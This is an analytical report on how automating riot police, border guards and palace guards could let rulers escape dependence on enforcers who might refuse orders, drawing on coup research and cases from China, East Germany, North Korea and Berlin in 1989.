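With b = 0.3 and c = 0.2, again as illustrative values, a general with forces of strength 2 stays loyal if the threat is at least 1.7. If machines double his strength to 4, he stays loyal only if the threat is at least 6, so threats from 1.7 up to 6 no longer keep him loyal. If the ruler instead gives the machines to his guard, doubling its strength to 2, the general's strength remains 2 and he stays loyal whatever the threat. The same armed robots can therefore make a ruler less secure if they go to the army and more secure if they go to the palace guard.

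In McMahon and Slantchev's model, a ruler who knows the size of the threat always avoids a coup, if necessary by keeping the army too weak to counter that threat. Coups happen when the general knows more about the threat than the ruler does. With machines that answered directly to him, the ruler would no longer need to keep his forces weak, and the regime might become much stronger without adding personnel.

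Paine (2022), in *Reframing the Guardianship Dilemma*, thinks this picture leaves out a general's option to stand aside and let an uprising win. Competent armies often survive a change of regime intact, as Bangladesh's did in 2024, so a large uprising gives them little reason to be loyal unless it is a radical movement that threatens everyone in the elite. If Paine is right, a ruler can't count on the threat of an uprising to keep his generals loyal, and machines are more useful to him because they have no careers to protect under the next government.

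The transition to machines may be dangerous for the ruler. Svolik (2013), in *Contracting on Violence*, argues that when the army is the only force able to defeat mass opposition, it uses that position to make demands. He finds that military intervention in politics is most likely when the threat from the masses is moderate. If buying machines reduces a ruler's need for his army as a smaller mass threat would, a ruler who starts out very dependent on the army would pass through the stage where it is most likely to intervene before he became safe. Generals who expect this have a reason to act early or to insist on controlling the machines themselves.

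### Ranking the roles

Four criteria help to rank enforcement roles by how much automating them would weaken the power to refuse:

- **Numbers needed.** A ruler can hand-pick a few hundred people but not tens of thousands, so large forces are more likely to contain people who would refuse.
- **Contact with the population.** Officers who live among the people they police have more reason to refuse. The evidence for this is mixed, since in Croissant's data the way rulers recruited soldiers mattered more than who was in the crowd.
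- **Place at the end of the chain.** Refusal counts for more when the ruler has nobody else to send.
- **Ease of replacement.** Automation is a nearer prospect where machines could do the whole job.

The scores run from 1 to 3, and a higher score means that automating the role is a stronger warning sign. They are rough judgements, like the numbers in the calculations.

| Role | Numbers needed | Contact with the population | End of the chain | Ease of replacement | Total |
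|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Riot police | 3: a large crowd takes thousands of officers | 3: they face fellow citizens in the street | 2: the army stands behind them, but the ruler calls it only if they fail | 2: machines can disperse a crowd more easily than arrest people | 10 |
| Border guards | 2: a long border takes many people, though fences reduce the number | 2: they meet people trying to leave, but often far from home | 2: nobody can easily bring back a person who has crossed, but the ruler can send other troops | 3: a border is a fixed line where any movement is suspicious | 9 |
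| Palace guards | 1: a ruler can hand-pick them | 1: they mostly see the ruler and his staff | 3: nobody stands between them and the ruler | 3: a small site with a known list of visitors suits machines | 8 |
| Nuclear custodians | 1: a few screened crews are enough | 1: they work in closed sites | 3: after the last crew member, only equipment remains | 2: the technical task is simple, but an error could start a war | 7 |
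| Prison officers | 2: prisons need staff day and night | 2: they know the prisoners but seldom face the public | 1: soldiers can take over a prison | 1: moving and searching people who resist takes hands | 6 |

Riot police, border guards and prison officers have mass roles, and nuclear custodians have a veto role. Palace guards are in between, because many of them share the work but a single officer can open a gate.

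The order of the middle rows depends on what a ruler fears. McMahon and Slantchev cite Svolik's finding that coups accounted for more than two-thirds of the unconstitutional changes of leader in dictatorships between 1945 and 2002. For a ruler worried mainly about coups, the end of the chain should count for more. If it counts double, palace guards tie with border guards, and riot police remain first.

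Automating nuclear custodians removes a check on catastrophic orders, but it does little to help a ruler control his own population, because nuclear weapons can't be used to police crowds. It is therefore weaker evidence of irreversible rule than its score indicates.

Secret police would also belong on a longer list. Dragu and Przeworski (2018) point out in *Preventive Repression* that authoritarian leaders stay in power mainly by stopping opponents from organising, and that the agents who do this can use their position to gain political influence or enrich themselves. A ruler who automated this work would owe those agents less.

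## Riot control and crowd dispersal

Riot police watch a hostile crowd, block its way, warn it, disperse it and arrest some of the people in it. Software can already watch and warn people without waiting for an officer. Machines that block or disperse a crowd mostly need an operator for each action, and hardly any machine can arrest a person and take them away.

### Watching and warning

Many of the best-documented police robots are Chinese. Using field data from Hangzhou, a study funded by the Chinese government estimated in 2022 that one patrol robot could cover 80 kilometres of streets and check more than 200 suspects a day, over ten times an average officer's workload (South China Morning Post, *Chinese robocop can boost police patrol resources 10-fold, survey finds*). The comparison overstates the robot's advantage, because officers on patrol do more than check suspects. The government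 also wanted robots that could detect unlawful gatherings, the first step in controlling a crowd.

AnBot, which China's National University of Defence Technology unveiled as a prototype in 2016, could patrol by itself for up to eight hours. It carried an electric riot-control device that worked only when staff triggered it remotely (The Washington Times, 2016). The RT-G, a ball-shaped robot from the Shenzhen company Logon Technology, now patrols city streets beside human officers. It recognises faces and can respond by itself or call for human help, according to eWeek's *China Tests Autonomous ‘Spherical’ Robot Police Unit in Cities* (2026).

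Hangzhou's traffic police stationed 15 robots around the city's West Lake and at busy junctions for the holiday that began on 1 May 2026, and the robots issued 11,897 warnings in three days, according to SOFX's *China Fields First Robot Traffic Police Squad* (2026). One model, the T2, uses cameras and radar to spot cyclists without helmets and then politely corrects them. CP24's *China puts robocops on traffic duty minus the arrest powers* (2026) describes a wheeled robot that has no gun or power to arrest and is still in a pilot project.

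A Hangzhou officer said the police robots were more effective than human officers. But the holidaymakers were not trying to defy anyone, and many of them gathered in the road to film the robots, according to The Independent's *China deploys country's first robot police squad* (2026). People listen to a riot officer's warning because they expect force to follow, so a robot with no force behind it can't give that kind of warning.

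### Blocking and dispersing

The Chinese state arms company NORINCO has built Fuxi, a humanoid robot of about 90 kilograms that carries a shield and a baton to block crowds. An operator controls it remotely through a system that copies their movements, and NORINCO calls it a tool under human control, the Greek news site Newsbomb reports. Fuxi would protect officers from stones, but if each robot needs its own operator, a ruler would still depend on just as many officers to obey orders.

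NORINCO's developers trained Fuxi's movements on data from armed police officers, according to the Ukrainian site Finance.ua. Software might eventually use such data to push people back without an operator, but nothing NORINCO has shown in public suggests that Fuxi can yet decide to use force.

Drones have made dispersal easier. By 2014 the South African company Desert Wolf was selling a drone that fired pepper balls. The Remote Control project's *Tear Gassing by Remote Control* (2015) examined how companies were developing and promoting such machines. Israeli forces dropped tear gas from drones on protesters at the Gaza border fence in 2018, and police in the Indian state of Haryana did the same to farmers marching on Delhi in 2024.

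Drone pilots can still refuse to gas a crowd, but a few dozen of them might do a job that would otherwise take hundreds of officers with grenade launchers, and a commander can hand-pick so few people. Drones therefore reduce a ruler's dependence on his riot police even though a person makes every decision to use them. But crowds come back once the gas clears, so somebody still has to hold the square.

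In 2022 the Israeli army installed a gun at a checkpoint in Hebron, in the occupied West Bank, that could fire tear gas, stun grenades and sponge-tipped bullets. A soldier fired it by remote control while software helped track the target, though a South China Morning Post video headline called it "AI-powered". Taiwan's state weapons institute offers a robot dog with a remote-controlled gun turret for both riot dispersal and combat. American police forces have armed robots too, so buying such a machine is not by itself a sign of authoritarian intentions.

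### Seizing

The Chinese company Nexwise sells a robot dog that fires a net at a person who raises a knife. The dog responds on its own to more than 200 situations, according to *How to catch a baddie*, a Straits Times article on a police technology fair in September 2026. Nexwise has sold its robots to 30 Chinese cities in nine provinces, and police used the dog at the National Games in 2025. The sales figures don't show how many of the dogs carry nets or how often one has fired a net at a person.

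This is the closest product on sale to AI-directed enforcement, because software decides whether to use force. But it is designed to stop one person with a knife, and officers still have to take the knife and lead the person away after the net catches them. AnBot's developers had tried to automate part of this work with a mechanical clamp for gripping suspects.

| Machine | Who decides to use force | Weapon | Stage |
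|---|---|---|---|
| AnBot | Staff, remotely | Electric device, clamp | Prototype in 2016 |
| RT-G | Unclear; it can respond by itself | Net guns and tear gas as options | On patrol with officers |
| Hangzhou traffic robots | Nobody; they only warn | None | Pilot, with 15 robots in May 2026 |
| Nexwise robot dog | Software | Net | On sale and in use in several cities |
| Fuxi | Operator whose movements it copies | Baton, shield | Exhibited in August 2026, still in testing |
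| Hebron gun | Soldier, remotely | Tear gas, stun grenades, sponge-tipped bullets | Trial from 2022 |
| Tear-gas drones | Pilot | Tear gas | Used on crowds in Gaza and India |

### A plan to do without riot police

The People's Armed Police, the Chinese force that deals with large-scale unrest, has more than 500,000 personnel, according to Rinaldi's *Waging War without Disruption* (2025). Engineers at its university, led by Du Bo, have studied how machines could put down an uprising with no officer or soldier on the scene. Their paper appeared in the journal *Command Control & Simulation*, and newspapers reported on it in April 2026. The scenario is hypothetical, and no police force is known to have deployed the system.

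In the scenario, rumours of a military coup draw a crowd to the central square of a large city, where it sets out to storm government buildings. The Italian newspaper il Giornale, in *Zero contatto fisico*, gives the fullest account of the response, which has four phases:

1. **Reconnaissance.** Drones scan the crowd and identify the people stirring it up.
2. **Blockade.** Uncrewed vehicles form mobile barriers that stop the crowd from advancing.
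3. **Cognitive warfare.** Other machines broadcast messages and jam communications, so that protesters can't spread their cause online.
4. **Arrest.** Drones, uncrewed armoured vehicles and robot dogs with nets and tasers pick out the agitators identified earlier.

The four phases cover watching, blocking, warning and seizing. None involves dispersing the crowd by force, because Du Bo's team expects the remaining protesters to go home once they have lost their leaders and their internet connection. This is doubtful. Egypt's government cut off the internet in January 2011, and the protests grew. Hong Kong's protesters in 2019 had no central leadership for police to remove. In the scenario, people are in the square because of a rumour, which would be harder to disprove if they were cut off from the news.

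An AI-based command system coordinates all four phases. Press accounts differ on what people would still do. According to il Giornale, supervisors away from the scene set ethical limits for the machines and give no tactical orders. TechRadar's *Robots are fighting wars and helping to quash riots* reports that people would still decide on arrests, but remotely. Both could be partly right if a person approved the list of agitators and the machines then did the rest, but the published accounts don't settle the question.

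A supervisor who must approve each arrest can still shirk by approving slowly or rejecting doubtful cases, but one who only sets limits beforehand can't. Either way, the ruler needs a handful of compliant supervisors instead of thousands of riot police.

The setting also affects what can be learned about China from the study. The study refers to Taipei as "New City", and its scenario has outside powers inciting violence to delay unification, so the city is apparently Taiwanese and under Beijing's control. Hsu (2025), a Taiwanese army officer, cites foreign research suggesting that the armed police might be responsible for rapid social control on the island. Engineers planning an occupation may worry more about casualties than about whether their troops will obey. But the same machines would work in a Chinese city, where the troops would be facing their compatriots.

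### What machines still can't do

A machine sent to arrest the leaders of a crowd must be able to identify them, and Il Giornale lists the difficulty of telling a violent instigator from a panicking passer-by as one of the main obstacles to the plan. If a crowd of 70,000, as many as marched in Leipzig, included 350 instigators, software that judged 99 per cent of people correctly would pick out nearly all 350, along with about 700 bystanders. At 90 per cent, it would pick out about 7,000 bystanders. Even 90 per cent could be optimistic, because an instigator in a dense crowd may look much like anyone else who is shouting.

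A ruler might accept that machines will sometimes arrest the wrong people, but each mistake uses up a net and a machine. Dispersing a crowd doesn't require picking out individuals, since tear gas falls on everyone. Machines are therefore likely to become useful for dispersing crowds before they become useful for arresting the right people in them.

Robots also depend on sensors and radio links. Craig Singleton, of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, told the Taiwanese reporter Wang (2026) that Taiwan should prepare to disable Chinese robots by jamming them. Few protesters own jammers, but in 2019 protesters in Hong Kong pointed lasers at police cameras and hid behind umbrellas. Under Du Bo's plan, the force would also have to keep its own channels open while jamming communications around the square. A Beijing expert cited by the South Korean newspaper Kyunghyang Shinmun warned that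 hackers could attack the central AI system and its network.

One way to cope with jamming is to let a machine carry on when it loses contact with its operator, but the operator then cannot stop it when he might want to. An engineer could therefore, for purely technical reasons, build a riot robot that keeps operating without contact, with no thought of officers who might disobey orders.

Batteries limit how long machines can hold ground. The robot dog that Taiwan's weapons institute uses runs for about three hours continuously, or eight to ten with pauses, according to the United Daily News. If recharging also took three hours, a city that wanted 1,000 such dogs on the street at all times would need 2,000, plus crews to swap batteries and make repairs. Those crews could become a chokepoint during long protests, such as those in Bangladesh in 2024, which lasted about five weeks.

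Nobody has published a reliable figure for how many machines it takes to control a crowd of a given size. *DDDAMS-based Urban Surveillance and Crowd Control via UAVs and UGVs*, a study for the Air Force Research Laboratory, planned the movements of drones and ground robots and measured the percentage of the crowd they covered. Covering a crowd is much easier than moving it. In the earlier formula, a machine that only watches adds nothing to M unless it lets fewer officers do the same work. *The People’s Liberation Army and New Technologies in Urban Warfare* (Román García, 2025) found that China had widely tested uncrewed systems for cities but that they were not yet mature.

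### Reasons for building them

Officials usually talk about manpower and safety. Hong Kong's police chief, Joe Chow, told the South China Morning Post that he wants robots and drones to save manpower but that they can't replace human beings (*Hong Kong police chief vows technology push*). At the September fair, exhibitors showed a remotely operated robot that retrieves explosives, and *GT on the spot* (Zhao, 2026) described a future with fewer people sent into danger.

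Kyunghyang Shinmun reports that some security analysts gave the South China Morning Post a political motive for Du Bo's plan. They said it could help the authorities avoid politically damaging crackdowns and the kind of bloodshed that scarred society in the past. A less bloody crackdown would be better for the people in the square, but it would also be easier to order. Singleton similarly argues that robots that take the first casualties in a war might make China's leaders more willing to attack.

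Preventing trauma among officers who put down riots would be another humane reason to use machines, although the press accounts of the study don't mention it. This reason would be hard to separate from the problem of refusal, because an officer traumatized by what he did to one crowd may be less willing to do it to the next. A machine that protects officers from this trauma also means the ruler doesn't have to deal with their reluctance.

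Journalists have been more direct about obedience than the officials. Chen, in *Meet China's RoboCop*, presented AnBot under a headline about an officer who doesn't "second-guess commands", and TechRadar's article on the Du Bo study opens with the point that robots won't refuse an order. These are the journalists' words, so they are not evidence that Chinese planners want robots for their obedience. Weber (2025) argues in *China's AI-Powered Surveillance State* that AI surveillance can reduce the Communist Party's reliance on human police, though he expects people to remain too inventive and unpredictable for it to control completely.

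### Telling a display from a replacement

Since the stated motives are much the same in either case, an observer has to look at how police use the machines. Several things would suggest that machines were replacing riot police:

- **The machines face people who resist them.** A robot that corrects cyclists or performs at a fair hasn't been tested in this way. A robot that holds a road against a crowd trying to get past has.
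- **No riot squad waits behind them.** If officers stand within reach of every robot, the ruler still needs those officers to obey. Footage of a real protest can show whether they are there, though they may be waiting in vans around the corner.
- **One operator controls many machines.** The number of people who must obey falls only when there are fewer operators than the officers they replace. A fair may hide this by showing a single machine with its operator out of sight.
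- **Machines take people away.** A net that holds a man until officers arrive leaves the arrest to them. A vehicle that could pick him up and drive him to a police station would remove one of the last tasks that need human hands.
- **Police practise with the radio links cut.** If the machines carry on blocking or seizing people during such an exercise, the operator's refusal to act no longer stops them.
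- **The machines are concentrated where the ruler needs them.** A few robot dogs in each of 30 cities look like ordinary sales to local police. Two thousand in the capital, with spare batteries and trucks to move them, would look like preparation for an uprising.

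## Border guards and control of exit

Rulers use riot police against people who stay and resist, and border guards against people who try to leave. Fences, cameras and patrols that keep foreigners out can also keep a ruler's subjects in. This second use is more relevant to irreversible rule, because leaving is one of the few ways a person can escape a government without waiting for others to join.

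Flight can also drain a regime of people it needs. Chronik der Wende's *Flight from the Republic* reports that about 2.7 million people left East Germany before the Berlin Wall went up in August 1961. That was roughly 225,000 a year, in a country of about 17 million. Between then and September 1989, just under 95,000 fled, or about 3,400 a year. The same account reports that more than 800 people died trying, while *Victims of the Wall*, on the city of Berlin's website, gives more than 600.

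Some rulers prefer to let their critics leave. Cuba allowed about 125,000 people to sail for Florida in 1980, and East Germany sold political prisoners to West Germany. But a ruler can choose who leaves only if he can stop everyone else at the border. If AI systems did most of the work in an economy, losing workers would hurt him less, and he might not care who left.

Border guards have a mass role, but a single guard who looks away can let a family out, whereas two or three riot officers who refuse change nothing. Suppose a border has 20 guard posts per kilometre and one guard in 50 takes bribes, so that on average there is a willing guard every 2.5 kilometres. If the ruler replaced nine posts in ten with machines that worked perfectly, there would still be a willing guard every 25 kilometres, and smugglers would soon know where. Escapes might therefore continue until the last stretches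 were automated and then stop quite suddenly, so an observer who waits for escapes to fall could notice the automation too late.

### East Germany's guards and its self-firing devices

Many East German border guards fled the country themselves. A Stasi report in the online Stasi-Mediathek archive lists 293 deserters from the border command in 1961, 77 per cent of all deserters from the army. Of these, 135 left before the border closed on 13 August and 158 in the rest of the year, so the monthly rate rose from about 18 to about 34.

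The Stasi responded by vetting the guards and recruiting informers among them. Desertion became rare, but guards were still better placed to escape than other soldiers. A Stasi report for 1978–79, which the website gvoon has transcribed, lists the attempts to reach the West that the Stasi knew about. Border troops succeeded in 8 of 14 attempts, and other members of the armed forces in 1 of 33. The authorities stopped the rest.

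Guards also served in pairs. If one soldier in ten wants to leave and officers pair soldiers at random, only one pair in a hundred will consist of two who want to leave. A later Stasi report records that 14 border troops deserted in one year, ten alone and four in pairs. Six of the ten who went alone first shot, disarmed, beat or locked up their companions. The border troops numbered about 47,000, so the regime had cut desertion to about 0.03 percent of the force that year without replacing any guards.

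From the early 1970s, East Germany used a device that could shoot people at the border without a guard deciding to fire. The SM-70 was a cone-shaped explosive charge fixed to the border fence. Disturbing its wires set it off, spraying steel fragments along the fence. It fired into East German territory, so it was no use against an invader. The state denied that the device existed. Michael Gartenschläger, a former political prisoner whose freedom West Germany had bought, took one down in March 1976 to prove that it did. Stasi men shot him dead about a month later, when he went back for another.

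The SM-70 needed no AI, and a deer could set it off as easily as a person. But it left people less chance to refuse than most modern systems do, because nobody had to act when a fugitive reached the fence. People still had to build and maintain it, and the Stasi kept watch on the one factory that made it. The Stasi had reason to worry about technicians too. Its report for 1981 describes a sergeant who serviced the electronics of the signal fence, which raised an alarm when touched, and who switched the alarm off to prepare his own escape.

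On 5 October 1983 the party leader, Erich Honecker, announced that East Germany would take down its roughly 60,000 devices. Workers had removed them all by the end of 1984, and the landmines by July 1985. Chronik der Mauer, an online history of the Wall, attributes the removal to a UN convention that came into force for East Germany in December 1983 and forbids using mines and similar devices against civilians. Money may also have mattered. West Germany had guaranteed a loan of a billion marks in the summer of 1983, and many people at the time saw the removal as part of what East Germany gave in return.

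Foreign pressure worked here partly because a government can blame a shooting on a nervous guard but has no such excuse for 60,000 identical devices. Removing the devices did not open the border, because the guards, fences and alarms remained and stayed effective until the crossings opened.

### Bornholmer Straße, 9 November 1989

On the evening of 9 November 1989 the Politburo member Günter Schabowski told a televised press conference that East Germans could leave immediately through any crossing. The Politburo had meant the rule to start the next morning and to require an application. Nobody had told the guards, and the officers at Bornholmer Straße, a crossing in the north of Berlin, learned of the rule from television shortly after seven, according to Orte der Einheit's *The Site Where the Wall Opened up*.

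Harald Jäger, the senior Stasi officer on duty, had been a loyal servant of the regime for 25 years, according to the historian Mary Elise Sarotte. He telephoned for instructions and got none that helped. He then let a few people out on condition that they lost their citizenship, but more people arrived. By eleven the crowd had reached 20,000, according to Time's *Nov. 9, 1989*, and Jäger was shouting at his men, "What shall I do? Order you to shoot?" At half past eleven he opened the barrier to everyone. At midnight the officers at six other crossings did the same, according to East Side Gallery's *And what makes me especially happy is that the Wall opened*.

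Jäger credits the citizens who gathered that evening with opening the border, according to The Local's *The guard who opened the Berlin Wall* (2014). Much of what is known about his reasoning comes from him, but television footage and Stasi documents support the sequence of events. The leadership had not planned the opening. The next morning Egon Krenz, who had replaced Honecker, asked who had got them into this situation, according to the historian Hertle's *Sofort unverzüglich*. Soon afterwards Krenz and Schabowski each claimed to have made the decision.

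Jäger had no clear order to refuse. His instructions did not cover the situation, so he had to decide what to do. Counting mutinies would miss this kind of power.

Suppose each crossing had been an automatic gate that opened only for someone with a valid exit visa. Hardly anyone in the crowd had one, so the gates would have stayed shut. Neither the television broadcast nor the danger of a crush would have changed the rule in the software. Someone at headquarters would have had to send a new instruction, and nobody there was ready to do that that night.

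The outcome would have depended on whether the gate was armed. An unarmed gate might not have held back 20,000 people for long, but they would have had to break it, and soldiers nearby could have treated that as an attack. If the gate had fired on anyone who forced it, as the SM-70 did at the fence, it would have killed the people at the front as the crowd behind, unable to see why they had stopped, pushed them forward.

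The regime would probably have gained a night, and by morning it could have applied its travel rule as planned, with queues at the visa offices. The opening might then have looked like a concession instead of a collapse. This probably would not have saved the government for long. East Germans were already leaving through Hungary and Czechoslovakia, whose borders East Berlin did not control, and hundreds of thousands were marching in the cities.

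An automatic system would also have changed how the opening spread. Seven sets of officers opened seven crossings within about half an hour, and the later ones could hear that others had already done it. Gates run from one control room would have opened together or not at all. One willing person there could have opened the whole border, but the ruler would have needed only a few obedient people to keep it shut.

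### How much a person decides at modern borders

Modern border systems leave more to people than the SM-70 did.

| System | What happens without a person | What a person must do | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| SM-70 | It fires when someone disturbs a wire | Install and maintain it | Inward |
| South Korean sentry guns | Software detects and tracks people | Approve firing, unless the lock is off | Outward |
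| Israeli guns on the Gaza fence | Sensors raise alarms | Aim and fire from a control room | Towards Gaza |
| Towers on the US border | Software detects people and alerts agents | Go out and make the arrest | Mostly outward |

South Korea began testing the SGR-A1, a fixed machine gun made by Samsung Techwin, on its border with North Korea in about 2010. The company said at the time that the gun could not fire without approval, but other descriptions mention an automatic mode. A later gun, the Super aEgis II from the South Korean firm DoDAAM, could originally fire without approval. DoDAAM's engineers have said that customers asked for safeguards, so the company required an operator to enter a password before the gun would fire.

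The operator of a South Korean sentry gun can refuse to fire only because the software is set to require approval. An owner with access to the code could quickly remove that requirement without visibly changing the gun. These guns face an enemy army across a strip of land where almost nobody has a reason to be, so they are little evidence of how South Korea treats its own citizens. Turned inward, the same guns could serve the purpose of the SM-70, the tripwire-triggered device East Germany mounted on its border fence to stop people from leaving, but they could also aim.

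From about 2008, Israeli soldiers in control rooms watched the Gaza fence on screens and could remotely fire machine guns mounted in towers, with a commander's approval. On 7 October 2023, Hamas drones dropped explosives on the cameras, guns and communications towers. The control rooms lost their video feeds, and fighters broke through the fence in dozens of places. At the Nahal Oz base, they reached the control room and killed or abducted many of the soldiers who watched the screens. Few troops were behind the fence that morning, partly because the army had relied on it.

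The machines at the Gaza fence all failed together, but an armed organisation had to plan for years to make that happen, and people trying to flee their own country seldom have drones or explosives. The fence also doesn't fit neatly into a distinction between keeping people in and keeping them out. It confines Gazans, but the Israeli government doesn't depend on them for taxes or soldiers, so confining them doesn't free it from depending on its own citizens.

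Unarmed towers on the American border use cameras and radar to feed software that detects people and vehicles, tracks them and alerts Border Patrol agents. *DHS Annual Assessment* (2026), an audit by the US Congress's Government Accountability Office, gives the number of towers in the field as 803 in one place and 830 elsewhere in the same entry. The government plans to have about 2,300 by March 2034, including 1,497 new long-range towers for coasts and waters. In 2024 it approved up to 42 more towers for $34 million, about $0.8 million each, and the programme expects about $1 billion from a law passed in 2025.

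GAO also found that the programme had run since 2022 without an approved baseline, the document that fixes its cost, schedule and performance goals. Officials blamed changes in funding and the number of towers they had to buy. They expected approval by January 2026 and said they would need more money than planned to keep the towers running.

Washington Technology's *AI-enabled watch towers set to proliferate along the border* (2026) reports plans to add AI to 148 existing towers in 2026 and to build 50 new ones. The head of Customs and Border Protection told Congress that four suppliers had passed an "autonomy test", according to FedScoop's *DHS moves forward on autonomous surveillance towers at the border*. The budget request for 2027 includes $96.6 million for a network of 890 towers, 95 of which have yet to be built.

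Specialists still have to watch the video from the towers on the Canadian border, and GAO's *U.S. Customs and Border Protection* (2026) found that the agency struggled to fill these posts. The shortage has grown since 2023 as the number of cameras has increased, FedScoop reports, and officials attribute it to low pay, slow background checks and few chances of promotion. The shortage is a good reason to buy towers that need less watching, and it is unrelated to whether agents obey. Taiwan has a similar motive. In June 2026 its weapons institute showed three robot dogs, one carrying a gun, that could patrol remote islands in the South China Sea. Radio Free Asia's *Taiwan's robodogs signal military shift to unmanned systems in rivalry with China* links them to an ageing population and a shrinking supply of soldiers.

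### Bribery and the closing of North Korea

North Korea's border with China shows how a state can close a porous border with very little automation. For decades the guards were the weak point because the state paid its officials little or nothing, and they took bribes from traders and people who wanted to leave. The broker Hwang Ji-sung has helped about 3,000 people flee since he left in 2009, according to *Inside Hwang's network, moving defectors, cash across N. Korea's hardening border* (Park, 2026).

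Guards shirked in other ways as well. A former soldier told Human Rights Watch that his unit was ordered to build a concrete wall but lacked the cement to do it. He said the men set tree trunks upright, painted them with watered-down cement and reported the wall finished.

Kim Jong Un had been tightening border controls since he took power in 2011, and the Covid-19 pandemic gave him a reason to go much further. In August 2020 the government ordered guards to shoot anyone who entered a zone of one to two kilometres along the border without permission. It also reportedly sent more than 2,000 special forces soldiers to patrol the border, watch the guards and stop them taking bribes. A guard in the city of Hyesan reportedly got three years of forced labour for helping a trader move two boxes of cigarettes.

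Human Rights Watch compared satellite images of 321 kilometres of North Korea's border with China, about a quarter of its length, from before and after early 2020. The number of guard posts rose from 38 to 6,506, and almost the whole stretch now has a fence. The images can't show whether the posts are staffed. Many may be empty, because keeping one guard in each around the clock would take about 19,500 people in three shifts.

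The number of North Koreans reaching South Korea fell from 1,047 in 2019 to 63 in 2021, then rose to 196 in 2023. Travel restrictions in other countries explain part of the fall, and most of the recent arrivals had already spent a long time abroad, so these numbers are a delayed and imperfect measure of escapes. But arrivals have stayed low since the pandemic. The Straits Times' *Currently impossible* (2026) reports that only 63 people arrived in the first half of 2026, and that China has put up hundreds of facial-recognition cameras on its side of the border.

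Landmines are the closest thing to an automatic weapon in these accounts. Fahy (2025), in *A New Low for North Korean Human Rights*, takes the deaths of several people from mines in 2023 as strong evidence that mines are part of the new controls, while Human Rights Watch treats the reports as unconfirmed. Otherwise the state relied on more guards, harsher punishments and a second force to watch the first. It now has to feed, intimidate and supervise all those people, and bribery could return if it slackens. Sensors and guns that worked without guards would remove that burden, so automation in North Korea would matter less for closing the border than for keeping it closed with less effort.

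### What an observer should check

The direction the equipment faces is the best first clue to its purpose, because official explanations are unreliable. East Germany called the Berlin Wall an anti-fascist protective barrier, but the SM-70 fragmentation charges on its border with West Germany were aimed at East Germans. Direction is obvious for guns and charges but not for rotating cameras, so an observer should look at what surrounds the cameras. Cleared ground, strips of sand that preserve footprints and extra fences on the inner side all suggest that the builders expect people to come from within. Much of this is visible in satellite images. A state worried about smugglers may build some of it too, and an army may mine its own side against infiltrators, so the laws on leaving also matter. If citizens can get passports and buy tickets out of the country, a few inward-facing sensors are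 less alarming.

At each gate, an observer should find out whether opening it needs a person on site, and whether a person on site can open it without permission. Jäger could lift his barrier. An officer beside an automatic passport gate may have a key, or may only be able to telephone a control room. The observer should also check whether the gate opens or locks when it loses power or its connection. Engineers may choose locking for ordinary security reasons, but a breakdown then keeps people in. Airports deserve as much attention as fences, because a central list of people who may not leave can take away a passport officer's discretion without any weapon.

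The number of guards per kilometre before and after a state installs machines helps show whether the machines replace guards or reinforce them. East Germany had 1,476.5 kilometres of outer barrier, according to Chronik der Mauer's *Abbau der Grenzsicherungsanlagen an der Staatsgrenze der DDR*, so its 47,000 border troops, including staff and men off duty, came to about 32 per kilometre. North Korea went from about one guard post every eight kilometres to 20 posts per kilometre in the areas studied, which is the reverse of automation. If a state put up sensors and armed towers, its guards fell from 32 per kilometre to 5, and still nobody got out, the machines would probably be doing the guards' work.

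Barracks are a better guide to guard numbers than guard posts, which may be empty. The count should include operators in distant control rooms and technicians who could switch a fence off. Guard numbers can fall for reasons other than automation, such as better relations with a neighbour or the neighbour starting to catch fugitives itself. A cut soon after the machines arrive is more suspicious where the ruler has recently sent one force to watch another, showing that he distrusts his guards, than where the country can't recruit enough of them.

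## Palace guards and leadership security

Palace guards can remove a ruler because they know where he sleeps, carry weapons near him and decide who else can reach him. *If You'll Be My Bodyguard* (Matthews, 2025) examined 387 coup attempts between 1950 and 2017 and found that plotters were significantly more likely to succeed if they captured the leader. Guard units that stayed close to the leader and outside the regular army's command made capture much less likely.

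A palace guard protects a ruler from everyone except its own members and commanders. In 2008, Mauritania's president dismissed four generals, and one of them, a former head of his guard, overthrew him (Nehanda Radio, *Why presidential guards stage coups*, 2015).

### Relatives, kinsmen and foreigners

Rulers often look for guards who would lose a great deal if the regime fell. Relatives seem suited to this role, but the rest of the regime might also accept one of them as the next ruler. In 1979 Teodoro Obiang, a military commander in Equatorial Guinea, overthrew his uncle, the president. Obiang then brought in Moroccan soldiers to guard him, and he was still president more than forty years later.

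Choosing guards from the ruler's ethnic group gives him more people to pick from and keeps out groups he has harmed. After the Indian army stormed the Golden Temple, the holiest Sikh shrine, in 1984, officials removed Sikhs from the bodyguard of the prime minister, Indira Gandhi. She had them brought back, and two of them shot her dead that October.

Foreign guards have few ties to anyone in the country except the ruler who pays them. Mehrl and Escribà-Folch (2023), in *The dictator’s legionnaires*, argue that such recruits depend on the ruler for their pay and status and would be easy targets if he fell. They also lack a following of their own, so they would struggle to govern if they seized power. In Bahrain, foreign recruits live in special compounds, which limits their contact with local people to work and policing. Security forces recruited mostly from Pakistan, Yemen and Jordan led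 the crackdown on protesters there in 2011.

Uganda's dictator Idi Amin relied heavily on soldiers from Sudan and Zaire. When disaffected officers rebelled in 1974 and initially captured the capital, several units under foreign commanders refused to join them. Amin's personal guard, under a Zairean commander, helped defeat the rebellion.

Mehrl and Escribà-Folch tested the wider pattern on autocracies between 1946 and 2010. Coup attempts occurred in 6.2 per cent of the 4,162 country-years, and having foreigners in the armed forces lowered the probability by between 3.4 and 4.1 percentage points. Mass uprisings began in 3.6 per cent of country-years, and foreign recruits lowered that probability by about 2.7 points after adjustment for other factors. Some of their further tests gave weaker results. The data cover whole armed forces, so they are only indirect evidence about the small units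 that guard rulers.

Automation offers a ruler enforcers without ties to the population, and hiring foreigners is an older way to get much of the same benefit. But a foreign guard's government may call him home, and he can refuse an order or help to take the throne, as Egypt's mamelukes did. A machine has no such ambitions, but its commander may well be a local general with a large following, who could govern if he used it to seize power.

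### Setting one force against another

Counterbalancing is political scientists' term for using rival forces to check an army. To test whether it works, Erica De Bruin used more than 2,200 documents, memoirs, news stories and other sources to describe the security forces of 110 countries over fifty years (De Bruin 2021, *6+1 Questions*). She recorded how each force was supervised, staffed, equipped and deployed, which let her separate forces that could stand up to the army from those that could not.

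De Bruin (2018) reports in *Preventing Coups d'état* that counterbalancing made coup attempts less likely to succeed but no less frequent. Creating a new force even raised the odds of an attempt in the following year. She also studied sixteen coup attempts in detail, twelve of which failed. Counterbalancing helped mainly by giving members of rival forces a reason to resist, since they could expect a new regime to demote or disband them. Making it harder for plotters in different forces to coordinate mattered less.

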